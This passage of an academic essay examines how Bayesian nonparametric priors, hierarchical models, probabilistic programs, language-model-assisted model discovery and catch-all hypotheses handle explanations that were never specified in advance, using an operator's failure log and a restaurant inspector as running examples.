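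Assumptions about error can matter as much as the spread. *On Misspecified Error Distributions in Bayesian Functional Clustering* (2025) studies the same comparison for whole curves and gives formulas for both independent errors and another error structure. For example, the operator might now take ten measurements in every episode and have 99 episodes in a cluster around 0, when all ten measurements in the next episode are 1.5. If the errors within an episode are independent, the existing cluster could explain these measurements only as ten separate coincidences, and the chance of a new cluster is 96%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, one modest drift could explain all ten, and the chance is 0.3%.

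A defender can point out that the model judges readings together. One reading of 3 has an 8% chance of belonging to a new cluster. If five readings of 3 arrive and the known cluster's predictions stay the same, the chance that at least one belongs to a new cluster is more than 75%. It would be 34% if the five chances were independent. The model therefore detects persistent oddities that no single reading would reveal, which a simple alarm threshold cannot do. Besides, any method of noticing surprises needs some standard of what is ordinary.

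Both points are fair, but they support the model as a detector. An engineer who gets a new cluster at 3 has good reason to investigate. The model itself, though, only adds another bell curve with the same standard deviation to its explanations. A base distribution over different shapes would relax this restriction, but someone would still have to specify the range of shapes.

### Events whose order matters

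Another way to use a Dirichlet process as a prior over theories is to count each random distribution P it generates as a theory of the observations. This prior is broad, since P can come arbitrarily close to any distribution for a single observation. But every one of these theories treats the observations as independent draws from P, and no amount of data can change that.

The consequences show up in a simple sequence that alternates +1, −1, +1, −1 forever. Take θ = 1 and a base distribution that gives each value a probability of 1/2. Linero's formula for the updated process combines the base distribution, with weight θ/(n + θ), and the observed frequencies, with weight n/(n + θ). After an even number of readings, the two values have occurred equally often, so the forecast for +1 is exactly 1/2. After an odd number, the forecast for +1 is above 1/2, even though the next value will be −1.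 It is 75% after one reading, 62.5% after three and 50.5% after 99. The forecast converges to 1/2 because it depends on the data only through the counts of the two values, which never differ by more than one.

A person would notice the alternation within a dozen readings. Bayesian updating would also detect it if the prior included that pattern. Suppose an operator gave a prior probability of one in a billion to strict alternation, without knowing which value came first, and the rest to the Dirichlet process. After 29 readings, alternation would be more probable than the Dirichlet process. An operator who used only the Dirichlet process would never reach that conclusion.

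Some actions are dangerous only in sequence. Suppose a system sometimes switches off the backup for maintenance (action A) and sometimes deletes old files to free up space (action B). Either is harmless alone, but data are permanently lost if B comes immediately after A. A log of 200 actions contains A 51 times, including the last entry, and B 50 times. In one version of the log, B followed A all 50 earlier times, and in another it never did. With θ = 1 and d = 0, the chance that the next action is B is 50/201, or 25%, in both versions. The operator needs to know whether the system is about to delete files, but the forecast is the same whether the system has always deleted them at this point or never has.

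People who work with these priors accept that exchangeability does not always hold. Wallach and colleagues describe it as one modelling assumption among others, and give news stories as an example of data with a natural order. Modellers usually respond by weakening the assumption. A sequence is partially exchangeable, or Markov exchangeable, if its probability depends only on the starting state and on how often each state followed each other state. *Proof of the Diaconis–Freedman Conjecture on partially-exchangeable processes* (2024) restates what Diaconis and Freedman proved about such sequences in 1980. If the sequence is certain to keep returning to its starting state, it behaves like a randomly chosen Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on the present one. This is de Finetti's theorem with Markov chains in place of independent draws. *Exchangeability, prediction and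 predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) also characterises these sequences in terms of forecasts, so a modeller can work directly with predictions, as with the urn rule.

In the backup example, the repair is to keep a separate urn for each preceding action. If B has always followed A, the chance of B after A is 50/51, or 98%. If B has never followed A, the chance is at most 1/51, or 2%, because the reserve is shared among everything that has never come after A. This is a large improvement, and it may be enough for many real systems.

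But the modeller has now fixed the kind of pattern one level up. In the repeating sequence +1, +1, −1, −1, each value is followed by itself half the time and by the other value half the time, so a model with a memory of one step again gives each value a probability of about one half. A model with a memory of two steps predicts this sequence correctly but fails on the repeating sequence +1, +1, +1, −1, +1, −1, −1, −1, where every pair of values is followed equally often by +1 and −1. There is a pattern of this sort for every fixed length of memory. Requiring the sequence to keep returning to its starting state also excludes systems that can break permanently, which are often the ones an operator worries about.

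An operator could instead log pairs of consecutive actions and treat "B straight after A" as a type. The first such pair would then count as a new type, and the prior would reserve some probability for it. This works only because the operator already suspected that pairs matter. Of the four arguments, this one seems the hardest to answer, because no choice of θ, d or the base distribution for single observations affects it.

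### Clusters that patch a poor fit

Neither the Dirichlet nor the Pitman-Yor formula for the probability of a new cluster has a term for how well the existing clusters fit. Under the Dirichlet process with θ = 1, the probability falls to 1/10,001 after 10,000 observations, even if the model has predicted them badly. If the probability measured openness to better explanations, one would expect it to rise when the existing explanations do badly.

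The model does respond to a poor fit by adding clusters, which creates a problem for anyone who wants to read the clusters as distinct causes. Extra clusters can come from two sources, the prior and a wrong component distribution.

Miller and Harrison (2013), in *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency*, study a very simple case in which the data come from a single bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their model is a Dirichlet process mixture with θ = 1. Its components are bell curves with standard deviation 1, and the base distribution for their centres is a standard bell curve. They prove that the posterior probability of a single cluster goes to 0 as the amount of data grows. It should approach 1, since the data come from one population and the model's component distribution is exactly right.

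Under the urn rule, an arrangement that sets one particular observation apart is n − 1 times less probable than the arrangement with everything in one cluster, but any of the n observations could be the one set apart, so the two factors nearly cancel. The data do little to change this balance, since a new cluster can place its centre close to the lone observation. These arrangements alone keep the probability of a single cluster below about 74% in the long run. Arrangements that set apart two, three or four observations also contribute, in proportions that shrink only like 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the two-cluster arrangements eventually become far more probable in total than the single cluster.

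A companion paper, *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (Miller and Harrison, 2013), extends the failure to Pitman-Yor mixtures and to a wide range of component distributions. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) reports inconsistency for mixtures based on the broader class of Gibbs-type processes. These results show that the probability does not settle on the true number, but not how serious the problem is with realistic amounts of data. *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022) makes this point and suggests that the choice of θ may matter more when the sample is finite.

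*Posterior concentration and adaptation of the mixing measure in Dirichlet process mixtures* (Ascolani, 2026) gives the best reply to date. Suppose the data come from a finite number K of well-specified components. Ascolani proves that, if θ is large enough, the number of clusters keeps growing like θ log n, as it does under the prior. But the share of observations outside K main clusters shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n, so a hundredfold increase in data cuts it roughly tenfold. Ascolani concludes that the clustering is very close to the true one, apart from clusters of vanishing importance, and that the number of clusters is a peculiar way to summarise the clustering.

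Tiny extra clusters are less of a concern for someone describing a population than for someone looking for rare and unfamiliar failures, which would also appear as tiny clusters. The theorem implies that a large log will contain tiny clusters that the prior created, in a number that depends on θ, even if the system has only K ways to fail. An operator who finds a cluster of three episodes among 10,000 cannot tell from its existence alone whether it reflects a new kind of failure. Discarding the tiny clusters would remove any real ones along with the false ones. Miller and Harrison also object that discarding them abandons the model without making clear what model would justify the result.

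### Learning the concentration from the data

Miller and Harrison hold θ fixed, whereas practitioners usually give it a prior and let the data inform it. *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures* (Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues, 2022) shows that this can restore consistency, meaning that the probability of the true number of clusters goes to 1. The main theorem requires components that are zero outside a bounded interval, such as uniform distributions or truncated bell curves. The true clusters must also be further apart than the width of a component, and the prior on θ must not favour large values too much. Consistency still fails with the same components if θ is fixed.

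The repair gets the number of clusters right by nearly ruling out new ones. Ascolani and colleagues prove that whenever the model finds the true number of clusters, the distribution of θ collapses to 0. Given the correct number, the expected value of θ shrinks roughly like 1/log n, so the chance of a new cluster falls faster than 1/n. This is sensible if there are no more clusters, and the theorem assumes that the true number is fixed.

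The prior on θ needs care, because one meant to express ignorance can strongly favor a single cluster. A common choice is a gamma distribution with both parameters close to 0. Vicentini and Jermyn (2025) prove in *Prior selection for the precision parameter of Dirichlet Process Mixtures* that as these parameters approach 0, the prior probability of a single cluster approaches 1.

Linero found a failure in the other direction, in a model that might seem extremely open. The Dirichlet process generates the observations directly, as in Ferguson's original use, and the data are continuous measurements that never repeat, so every observation is of a new type. Under the model, the absence of repeats is evidence that θ is large, and a large θ gives more weight to the base distribution. If the prior on θ is exponential with rate 1, the estimated distribution converges to a mixture of about 68% the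 true distribution and 32% the base distribution. With a half-Cauchy prior, which allows much larger values of θ, the estimate converges to the base distribution itself. A half-normal prior, which makes large values very improbable, gives the right answer.

Linero came across the mistake while reviewing work by an analyst who wanted to "express ignorance" about how much weight the prior guess deserved. The example illustrates the view that a new cluster is only more of the same. With the heavy-tailed prior, if every observation is new, the analyst ends up completely confident in the distribution they wrote down at the start. Linero notes that this particular failure does not affect Dirichlet process mixtures.

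### When the component distribution is wrong

Ascolani's reassuring result depends on the component distribution being right. Suppose instead that one cause produces running times with a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than a bell curve. With scale 1, about one reading in 150 lies more than 5 units from the centre, compared with about one in 1.7 million for a bell curve with standard deviation 1. In the earlier calculation, a reading of 5 belonged to a new cluster with probability 99.6%, so the model will keep opening clusters for readings that all come from this one cause.

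*Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (Cai, Campbell and Broderick, 2020) studies mixtures with a finite but unknown number of components, which statisticians often recommend as a cure for the Dirichlet process's extra clusters. It proves that if no finite mixture of the chosen family matches the source, then under mild conditions the posterior probability of any particular number of components goes to 0 as data accumulate. This holds even when the source is very close to the family, because more data reveal smaller discrepancies, which the model can reduce only by adding components.

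Cai and colleagues fitted mixtures of Gaussians to data sets of 50 to 10,000 observations. When the data came from one or two Gaussians, the estimated number of clusters settled on the correct value. When the data came from one or two Laplace distributions, or when 99% came from two Gaussians and only 1% from a Laplace distribution, the estimate kept rising as the data sets grew. In measurements of gene activity in 3,008 mouse brain cells, the estimate matched the accepted number of cell types with a sample of 100 cells, then exceeded it as the sample grew.

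The theorem does not cover Dirichlet process mixtures. Cai and colleagues conjecture that the same divergence holds there, and Ascolani and colleagues expect that slight misfit would probably undo their own consistency result. In a smaller experiment consistent with these expectations, *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) fitted a Dirichlet process mixture of bell curves to data from three clusters and found five. It recovered the three when the fit used a Huber loss, which limits the influence of outlying points.

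A defender can correctly answer that the extra clusters improve the model's predictions by bringing its overall distribution closer to the truth. Li, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes*, distinguish predicting data from finding the processes that produced them, and argue that a method that pursues prediction will add spurious structure to make up for the model's faults. Two bell curves that jointly imitate one heavy-tailed cause may give better, useful predictions of running times, but there is still only one cause.

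Li and colleagues propose a criterion aimed at the second goal. For each candidate number of components, it measures how far the data assigned to each component depart from that component's predicted shape. It ignores departures below a tolerance ρ (rho), adds up the rest, and chooses the smallest number of components that minimizes the total. They prove that, for mixtures, this recovers the true number under conditions that include a sufficient gap between the data and every model with too few components. The user has to supply the tolerance or choose a procedure for setting it, so an operator counting a system's ways of failing first has to decide how poorly a bell curve may describe one of them. With a tolerance of 0, the criterion would treat every small misfit as a reason for another component, while with a very large tolerance it would always choose a single component.

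## The case for putting the openness into the base distribution

When a single theory generates every episode in the log, its prior probability is whatever the base distribution gives it, regardless of θ. Someone who wants room for new explanations could therefore leave θ and d alone and change the base distribution. This can be a rule that builds theories out of parts, rather than a bell curve over cluster centres. Such a rule can give some probability to infinitely many theories without anyone listing them.

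A short rule of this kind handles many of the ordered sequences that the plain urn handles badly. The rule first draws a memory length m, with probability 1/2 for no memory, 1/4 for one step, 1/8 for two steps, and so on. It then keeps a separate urn for every possible run of m readings. For example, no memory shorter than three steps can predict the repeating sequence +1, +1, +1, −1, +1, −1, −1, −1, and a three-step memory starts with a probability of only 1/16. If each urn has θ = 1 and a base distribution that gives the two values equal probability, and scoring starts at the fourth reading, a three-step memory is 13 times as probable as all shorter memories combined after 16 forecasts, and about 1,000 times as probable after 24, without the operator having to think of the pattern beforehand.

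The rule still misses some simple patterns. Suppose the sequence has one +1, one −1, two +1s, two −1s, three of each, and so on. No fixed amount of memory is enough to predict where every run ends, although a very short computer program could print the whole sequence. To capture patterns like this, a richer rule would have to generate programs.

### Theories that generate theories

*The Structure and Dynamics of Scientific Theories* (Henderson, Goodman and colleagues, 2010) develops this idea into an account of scientific change using hierarchical Bayesian models, which arrange theories on several levels. Each theory specifies how to build the theories one level down and gives a probability for each. This specification serves as a base distribution.

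Their first example is fitting a curve to points on a graph. The bottom level contains specific curves, such as y = 2x + 3. The next level contains models that fix the highest power of x, so Poly1 generates straight lines and Poly2 generates quadratics. The top level contains two ways of writing curves: as sums of powers of x, or as Fourier series, which are sums of sine waves. The data bear directly only on the specific curves. A higher-level theory is judged by the average probability its curves give the data, weighted by how probable the theory makes each curve.

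Two recipes can be rivals even if they sometimes produce the same curve. Suppose Poly1 has probability 0.6 and Poly2 has 0.4, and Poly2 produces a straight line a tenth of the time, by setting the coefficient of x² to 0. The probability that the true curve is a straight line is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64. The probability that it is a quadratic or a straight line is 1, which is at least as large, as logic requires. Poly1 can still be more probable than Poly2, because they are competing accounts of how the curve arose. Averaging over the curves a recipe can build also counts against a flexible recipe, since most of its curves fit the data badly.

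Henderson and colleagues tried the top level on noisy points from the cubic curve 100(x − 3)(x − 12)(x − 17), using 20 random data sets. Polynomials and Fourier series each started with a probability of 1/2. The Fourier series were ahead when there were only a few points, but the probability moved to the polynomials, the correct form, as points accumulated. Bayes' rule can therefore shift belief from one whole form of explanation to another when both are on the list from the start, though it may favour the wrong one when there are few points.

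### A disease that nobody had described

Their second example comes closer to an unforeseen explanation. It uses causal graphs, diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. A higher-level theory, called a schema, sorts the variables into behaviours, diseases and symptoms, and allows arrows only from behaviours to diseases and from diseases to symptoms. To build a graph, the schema draws the number of variables in each class, with larger numbers less probable, and then includes each permitted arrow with a fixed probability.

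Suppose the data show that factory workers tend to have chest pain. The schema rules out a direct arrow from factory work to chest pain. The connection could run through a disease already in the graph, but then factory workers should tend to have that disease's other symptoms too. If they do not, the best remaining graph has an extra disease between factory work and chest pain. Nobody had described this disease, but graphs that contain it always had a small probability under the rule.

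An example with invented numbers shows how the small probability can grow. The graph with the extra disease starts out 1,000 times less probable than the graph that uses a known disease. The known disease makes half of its sufferers cough, and coughs are otherwise rare. The symptoms of a factory worker who has chest pain without a cough are then about twice as probable under the graph with the extra disease. After ten such workers the two graphs are about equally probable, and after 20 the graph with the extra disease is about 1,000 times as probable as the other.

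The schema can also be learned. Henderson and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment by Mansinghka and others with 16 variables, each a disease or a symptom. After 20 examples, the learner gave most of its probability to the correct schema, although it could not yet identify any particular arrow. After a few more examples, it detected the arrows almost perfectly. A learner that started with all graphs equally probable kept giving substantial probability to arrows that do not exist, such as those from symptoms to diseases.

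Henderson and colleagues offer this as a better treatment of new theories than the catch-all hypothesis. Bayesians who use a catch-all take some probability from it whenever a new theory arrives. Henderson and colleagues object that there is no principled way to decide how much probability the catch-all should start with or how to update the probabilities when the new theory arrives. The schema's rule settles both questions for the extra disease, which has a definite prior and gives a definite probability to every observation.

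Henderson and colleagues say their method applies only if the hierarchy is fixed and known, and can reasonably be expected not to change during the investigation. In a footnote they take up the philosopher John Earman's distinction between weak revolutions, where the new theory was already in the hypothesis space but nobody had articulated it, and strong revolutions, where it was outside the space. They claim to cover only weak revolutions, but they doubt that pure strong ones are common, because supposed examples usually turn out to draw heavily on earlier frameworks.

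Their own example from molecular biology shows the risk. In 1958 Francis Crick proposed, as a guide to research, that information flows from DNA to RNA to proteins and not in the other direction. The discovery of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, later showed that information sometimes flows back. A biologist whose hierarchy contained only Crick's schema would have given this reverse flow a probability of 0, and no data could have raised it.

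### New clusters that run a program

A hierarchy of this kind does not need a Dirichlet process, but the process becomes useful when the same structures recur, because it allows a structure built once to be reused. The link between the hierarchy and the process is clearest in Church, a programming language that Goodman, Mansinghka and colleagues introduced in the 2008 paper *Church*. A Church program can make random choices, so it defines a probability distribution over its possible results.

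Many programming languages support memoization, which stores the result of a calculation so the computer need not repeat it. Church adds a random version called DPmem. Each time the program needs a result, DPmem uses the urn rule to choose between returning a stored result and running the calculation again. Goodman, O'Donnell and Tenenbaum, in *Non-parametric models*, explain it with the Chinese restaurant, where an occupied table corresponds to a stored result and an empty table to a fresh calculation.

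Suppose an operator writes a program that describes a failure as a sequence of steps. The program works as follows.

1. It draws a step from a list of ten, such as "switch off the backup" or "delete old files".
2. It tosses a fair coin. Heads ends the sequence, and tails sends the program back to draw another step.

Each one-step failure has probability 1/10 × 1/2 = 1/20, and each two-step failure has probability 1/400. The operator then wraps the program in DPmem with θ = 1. For the first episode the store is empty, so the program runs and DPmem stores the result. For the second, DPmem returns the stored result with probability 1/2 and otherwise runs the program again. For episode 101, the program runs with probability 1/101. The chance that it runs and produces "switch off the backup, then delete old files" is 1/101 × 1/400, or one in 40,400. That probability is the same even if nobody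 had thought of the two steps as a dangerous pair.

Here the new-cluster probability is the chance that the program runs, and the program may produce a failure that is already in the store. If the log contains five types, all with one step, this happens in a quarter of runs, so the chance of a type never seen before is 0.74%, not the 0.99% that the urn rule gives for a new cluster. The concentration θ controls only how often the program runs, not which failures it can produce.

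Goodman, O'Donnell and Tenenbaum use the same device for language. Their program builds words from 14 speech sounds and stores them for reuse. The Church paper includes a grammar with no fixed number of rules, in which a fresh draw creates a new rule that may use a grammatical symbol no earlier rule used.

New clusters can also bring new relations. In the infinite relational model, which Charles Kemp and colleagues introduced in 2006, the urn rule sorts people into groups, and each ordered pair of groups has its own probability that a member of the first talks to a member of the second. Goodman, O'Donnell and Tenenbaum apply the model to 12 observations about six people. Tom, Fred and Jim talk among themselves, and so do Mary, Sue and Ann. In the six observations that pair a woman with a man, the woman does not talk to the man.

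If all six people form one group, a single probability covers six conversations and six silences. With two groups of three, each pair of groups has its own probability, and all the observations for a given pair agree. With the settings in the example, the data are 400 times as probable under two groups as under one. The urn rule with θ = 1 gives this division a prior probability 30 times lower than that of a single group, so the two groups are about 13 times as probable after seeing the data. A seventh person who fitted neither group could start a third, which would get new probabilities for its interactions with the other two.

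Latent-cause models, such as the well-known one Samuel Gershman, David Blei and Yael Niv published in 2010, apply the urn rule to learning in animals. If a rat learns in one cage that a tone comes before a shock, and then hears the tone many times without a shock in a different cage, it is often afraid of the tone again when it returns to the first cage. The model explains this by assuming that the rat attributes its experiences to hidden causes and can infer a new cause at any time. The rat attributes what happens in the second cage to a new cause, so the old one keeps its link between tone and shock.

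These clusters are much richer than a second bell curve with the same standard deviation, because a new group or hidden cause can change what a person expects in many situations at once. The form of explanation is still fixed, since the relational model can explain conversations only by group membership. Church can loosen this restriction because it is a universal language whose programs can write and run other programs. The base distribution can then be a program that generates programs, including the short one that prints the sequence of growing runs.

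### Language models that write the theories

Someone still has to write the generating rule, and a rule that covers many subjects is hard to write by hand. Researchers have recently tried getting candidate theories from language models instead. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes a new probabilistic program for each problem. A language model translates the observations and questions into code, adds background knowledge that seems relevant, and writes a program that connects the variables. A standard Bayesian procedure then runs the program to get the answers.

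Wong and colleagues compared the system's answers with those of people who read short stories about sports tournaments and judged questions such as how strong an athlete was or who would win the next match. In the first experiment, 78 people were told how the variables were related. In the second, 80 people were told only the variables' names. In the third, 20 people made up new details that would change their predictions, and another 20 judged the stories with these details added. One detail was an energy drink, which the system's program represented by multiplying an athlete's pulling strength by 1.3.

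In all three experiments the system generally agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. Its advantage over the same language model answering without a program was greatest in the third, where the researchers' hand-written models did not apply because they lacked the new variables. This is good evidence that a system can add variables nobody had specified for it. But the experiments tested agreement with human judgment, not whether the programs were true. The system also had trouble inventing new building blocks. It could make sense of an athlete who was fast until an injury in the fourth match only after the researchers gave it an example program that put events in order of time.

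Yuh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models*, test whether such a system can find the correct law in simulated experiments where they already know it. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, proposes formulas. A separate program fits each formula, calculates how probable it makes the data, and keeps up to 12 of the best. The program then chooses the next experiment and reports back to the language model where the current formulas go wrong.

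In one run, the pool did not contain the true law, 1 − e^(−kx), until the ninth observation. The law then became the most probable formula, fell behind another for a while, and returned to the top. On three of the four sets of tasks, the system found the exact form of the law in some runs, while the main rival system never did. In a separate test with 217 runs, Yuh and colleagues put the true formula in every pool. The language model picked it 79.3% of the time, compared with 84.8% for a choice based on the calculated probabilities. Fitting and choosing formulas numerically also cut the prediction error to about a fifth of the error from having the language model predict the results directly.

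The system is open only to laws that its notation for formulas can express. In 12 of the 84 runs, the notation could not express the true law, so the test of finding exact laws covered the other 72. One optical law, for instance, needed sines and cosines, which were not among the permitted operations for that set of tasks.

The probabilities are shares within the current pool, so they add up to 1 even when every formula in the pool is false. Kevin Murphy's *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), in which a language model writes each candidate as a program, also divides its probability among a finite pool. If an eleventh formula enters a pool of ten in Yuh and colleagues' system, the original ten keep their odds relative to each other, as reverse Bayesianism requires. But the new formula goes from a prior of 0 to the same prior as the others, although the system had reserved no probability for it.

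*Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) fixes a prior over infinitely many programs at the start and uses a language model only to suggest which programs to examine. Its theoretical guarantees depend on the prior, and the quality of the suggestions affects only how efficient the search is in practice. This approach is closer to the position Henderson and colleagues defend, since every program has a definite probability before anyone proposes it.

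### Being in the space and being found

The philosopher Donald Gillies argued in 2001 that Bayesian methods are valid only when the set of theories is fixed and known, and can reasonably be expected not to change during the investigation. He thought it would be a "waste of time" to begin every investigation by considering all the hypotheses that might come up. Henderson and colleagues answer that this is unnecessary, because a computer can start with one theory, alter it at random, and compare the old and new versions by their prior probability and their fit to the data. It then keeps one of them according to a rule that, in the long run, makes it visit each theory in proportion to its posterior probability. The method needs only the ratio of the two theories' posterior probabilities, so it may never consider most of the possible theories.

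This seems a good answer to the complaint about listing, but "in the long run" can mean a very long search. Random changes find a theory quickly if similar theories also fit fairly well, because the search can improve step by step. Suppose instead that a failure needs five particular steps in order, and that any four of them explain nothing without the fifth. With ten possible steps there are 100,000 sequences of length five, and nothing guides the search toward the right one. Goodman and colleagues admit that Church's flexibility makes inference require much more computation, and that their implementation was not efficient enough for typical uses in machine learning. Language models may help by making better guesses, but *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (Wahl, Schenk and colleagues, 2026) identifies the language model's ability to propose relevant structures as the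 bottleneck.

A theory in the space can also have an extremely small prior. This is unavoidable because the priors must add up to 1, so at most 1,000 theories can have a prior of 1/1,000 or more. Suppose that each extra binary digit in a program halves its prior. A theory 100 digits longer than its rival then starts at odds of about 1 to 10³⁰. If every episode is twice as probable under the longer theory, the two are level after 100 episodes. If every episode is only 1% more probable, this takes about 7,000 episodes. A small prior is therefore a much more serious obstacle for a theory about something that has happened once than for a theory about frequent events.

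The psychologist Perfors, in *Bayesian Models of Cognition* (2012), responds to the complaint that a system which only chooses among built-in hypotheses is not really learning. Perfors distinguishes the latent hypothesis space, which contains everything a learner could represent, from the explicit space, which contains the hypotheses it is considering. The latent space is like all the documents someone could type on an English typewriter, and the explicit space is like the pages typed so far. *The Tempest* is in the latent space before anyone types it, but nobody can read or edit it yet. A poem in Russian is not in the latent space.

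On this account, learning moves hypotheses from the latent space to the explicit one and tests them there. Perfors argues that if a rule explains how a learner adds a hypothesis to the latent space, that rule already defines a larger latent space containing the hypothesis. If no rule explains the addition, the hypothesis appeared at random. For example, giving a typist a Cyrillic keyboard makes Russian poems possible, but the relevant space is then the set of possible keyboards. Every learner, including the human brain, must therefore have a built-in latent space.

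The argument appears sound, and it means that being fixed is not in itself a flaw in Henderson and colleagues' hierarchy. But it does not show that a particular hierarchy is rich enough. Perfors agrees that the useful questions are how large the latent space is and how strongly the prior favours some parts of it.

Whether an implicit theory counts as new also depends on how we define an open hypothesis space. One definition is a set of explanations that can come to include kinds not specified at the start. If "specified" means that someone had described the kind, a generating rule can meet this definition, because nobody had described the sequence with a memory of three steps. If "specified" means that the rule could produce the kind, no rule meets the definition, and by Perfors's argument no person does either. The first reading is more useful because it at least distinguishes a bell curve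 with a movable centre from a program that writes programs.

On the first reading, openness is a matter of degree that depends on how much the rule can build and how well the search explores those possibilities. The new-cluster probability measures neither. With θ = 1, the chance of a new cluster in episode 101 is 1/101 whether the base distribution is a bell curve or a generator of programs. The operator's ten-step program can produce sequences of any length, but if none of the ten steps is "forge a signature", every failure that involves a forged signature has probability 0. The operator could add an eleventh step after seeing such a failure, but the urn rule and the old program would not determine how much probability the new step should get.

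## The case for a separate catch-all hypothesis

If a program that generates failures cannot produce a forged signature, its operator can still reserve some probability for the hypothesis that none of the program's theories is true. Supporters of this catch-all hypothesis think every model leaves something out, however rich it is. They disagree about how much probability the catch-all should have and whether data can change that probability.

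Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, describe a food safety inspector who orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for Salmonella. The inspector assumes that a dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20% chance if it does not. All five tests are positive. The probability of this result is one in 10 billion for a careful kitchen and one in 3,125 for a careless one. If the inspector thought the two equally likely beforehand, a careless kitchen is now more than three million times as probable as a careful one.

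But five positives would be surprising even in a careless kitchen, so the inspector thinks of another explanation. The test strips may be contaminated, so that they turn positive whatever they touch. Ordinary Bayesian updating cannot raise the probability of this idea, because it was not on the list and its prior was 0, although most people would say that the five positives strongly support it.

### Shaving theories off the catch-all

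In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony proposed that scientists should divide their belief among the hypotheses that someone has seriously suggested, and always add a catch-all. He gave the catch-all no numerical probability. Wenmackers and Romeijn agree with this choice, on the grounds that people usually choose a theory's prior by comparing it with other theories, and the catch-all has no content to compare.

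In 1992 John Earman described how a catch-all with a numerical prior would work. When someone thinks of a new theory, its prior is "shaven off" the catch-all, and the older theories keep theirs. Earman compared the catch-all to a well of probability for theories not yet born, but he was not satisfied with the idea, partly because every theory that draws on the well leaves less for the next. Suppose the catch-all starts at 10% and each new theory takes half of what remains. The first gets 5%, and the tenth gets about 0.01%. The tenth would still overtake a rival that started at 45% after 13 observations, if each were twice as probable under the tenth theory as under the rival. The catch-all shrinks with each new theory, whereas the black ball in a Pitman-Yor urn gains weight with every new type.

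Earman also doubted that shaving off describes scientific revolutions, in which the new theory is radically unlike the old ones. One might reply that Bayesian reasoning applies only between revolutions. Earman's answer, quoted in Aronowitz's *The Problem of New Theories*, is that if every withdrawal from the catch-all counted as a revolution, revolutions would occur "with monotonous frequency", and Bayesian reasoning would hardly ever apply.

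### The probability of heads given "something else"

Bayes' rule uses the probability of the data under each hypothesis, called the hypothesis's likelihood. In a discussion in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (Savage, 1962), several statisticians argued about whether a catch-all has a likelihood. George Barnard held that nobody can list all the hypotheses that might explain some data. Probabilities must add up to 1 over all the possibilities, so he concluded that scientists should compare hypotheses by their likelihoods, which need not add up to 1.

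Leonard Savage answered that one can always complete the list of hypotheses with "something else". He admitted that the probability of a particular observation given "something else" is vague, but thought the addition workable as long as "something else" is rather improbable. His example was the melting point of californium. Californium might not have one, because it might turn straight into gas or soften like glass. A chemist can still use Bayes' rule to find a distribution for the melting point, given that there is one.

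Barnard was not persuaded and asked for the probability that a penny comes up heads given "something else". Dennis Lindley replied that a posterior probability only compares the hypotheses already suggested, and that if someone thought of a brilliant new one, "well of course we bring it in". Maurice Bartlett objected that its prior would then be 0 one day and positive the next. Lindley said the prior was never 0 but some small amount ε, and that the other probabilities were conditional on the remaining 1 − ε. Barnard pointed out that ε might be anything up to 1.

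In the restaurant example, the posterior depends heavily on how probable the data are under the catch-all. Suppose the catch-all has a prior of 5% and the careful and careless kitchens split the rest equally. If five positives are certain under the catch-all, the posterior probability of a careless kitchen is 0.3%. If they are impossible under it, the probability is almost 100%. Savage's condition doesn't help much, because even with a prior of 0.1% for the catch-all, the probability of a careless kitchen ranges from 14% to almost 100%. A tiny catch-all can be ignored only while some listed hypothesis predicts the data reasonably well, and the inspector starts to worry about the catch-all when none does.

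Lindley's last defence was that a conditional probability of one third always means a willingness to bet at 2 to 1. Barnard answered that this holds only if you know that the condition is true. I. J. Good suggested a conditional bet, which is called off if the condition is false. Barnard's argument seems stronger. Adding a catch-all does not change the odds of three million to one, but the inspector has to decide whether to close the restaurant, and that decision, unlike Good's bet, is not called off if the truth turns out to be something else.

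### Working without a number

Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that the catch-all has no definite likelihood and build a theory around this. They treat a hypothesis as a set of probability functions, each of which assigns a probability to every possible sequence of observations. The careful kitchen is a set with one member, in which each dish has an independent 1% chance of testing positive. The catch-all is the set of all probability functions that no current theory produces. It includes the functions for every other fixed infection rate and those in which one dish's result depends on another's, so the inspector can later give up the assumption of independence.

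They offer two ways to reason with such a set. The "vocal" version writes the catch-all's prior as an unknown τ (tau) between 0 and 1, and its likelihood as an unknown function. The careful and careless kitchens each have a prior of (1 − τ)/2. Every posterior probability contains these unknowns, so none has a definite value, but the unknowns cancel in the odds between two listed hypotheses.

The "silent" version leaves out unknown explanations and makes every probability conditional on the current list. It looks like ordinary Bayesian reasoning, except that the inspector does not claim that the true explanation is on the list.

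Both versions need a second update rule, besides Bayes' rule, for when a new theory arrives. This rule keeps the odds among the old theories unchanged, as in reverse Bayesianism. In the vocal version, the inspector splits τ into a prior for the new theory and a smaller unknown for the new catch-all, then applies Bayes' rule to the evidence already in hand. In the silent version, the inspector can choose a posterior p for the new theory directly and multiply the old posteriors by 1 − p.

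Suppose the inspector gives contaminated strips the same prior as each kind of kitchen. Five positives have probability 1 if the strips are contaminated and 0.00032 if the kitchen is careless, so contamination is 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen. So the old evidence supports the new theory, as it should. Wenmackers and Romeijn recommend a hybrid in which people reason silently most of the time and vocally when a new theory arrives.

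Earman's reserve cannot run out on this account, because τ has no definite value. We can even suppose that τ is very close to 1, as a radical sceptic would, and still rank the listed theories by how well the data support them. However, the inspector never learns the absolute probability of any theory, as Wenmackers and Romeijn openly accept. They also leave outside their theory when to look for a new hypothesis and what to do when the set of possible observations changes. If an operator's log records only running times, a forged signature would change that set, so their catch-all would not contain it.

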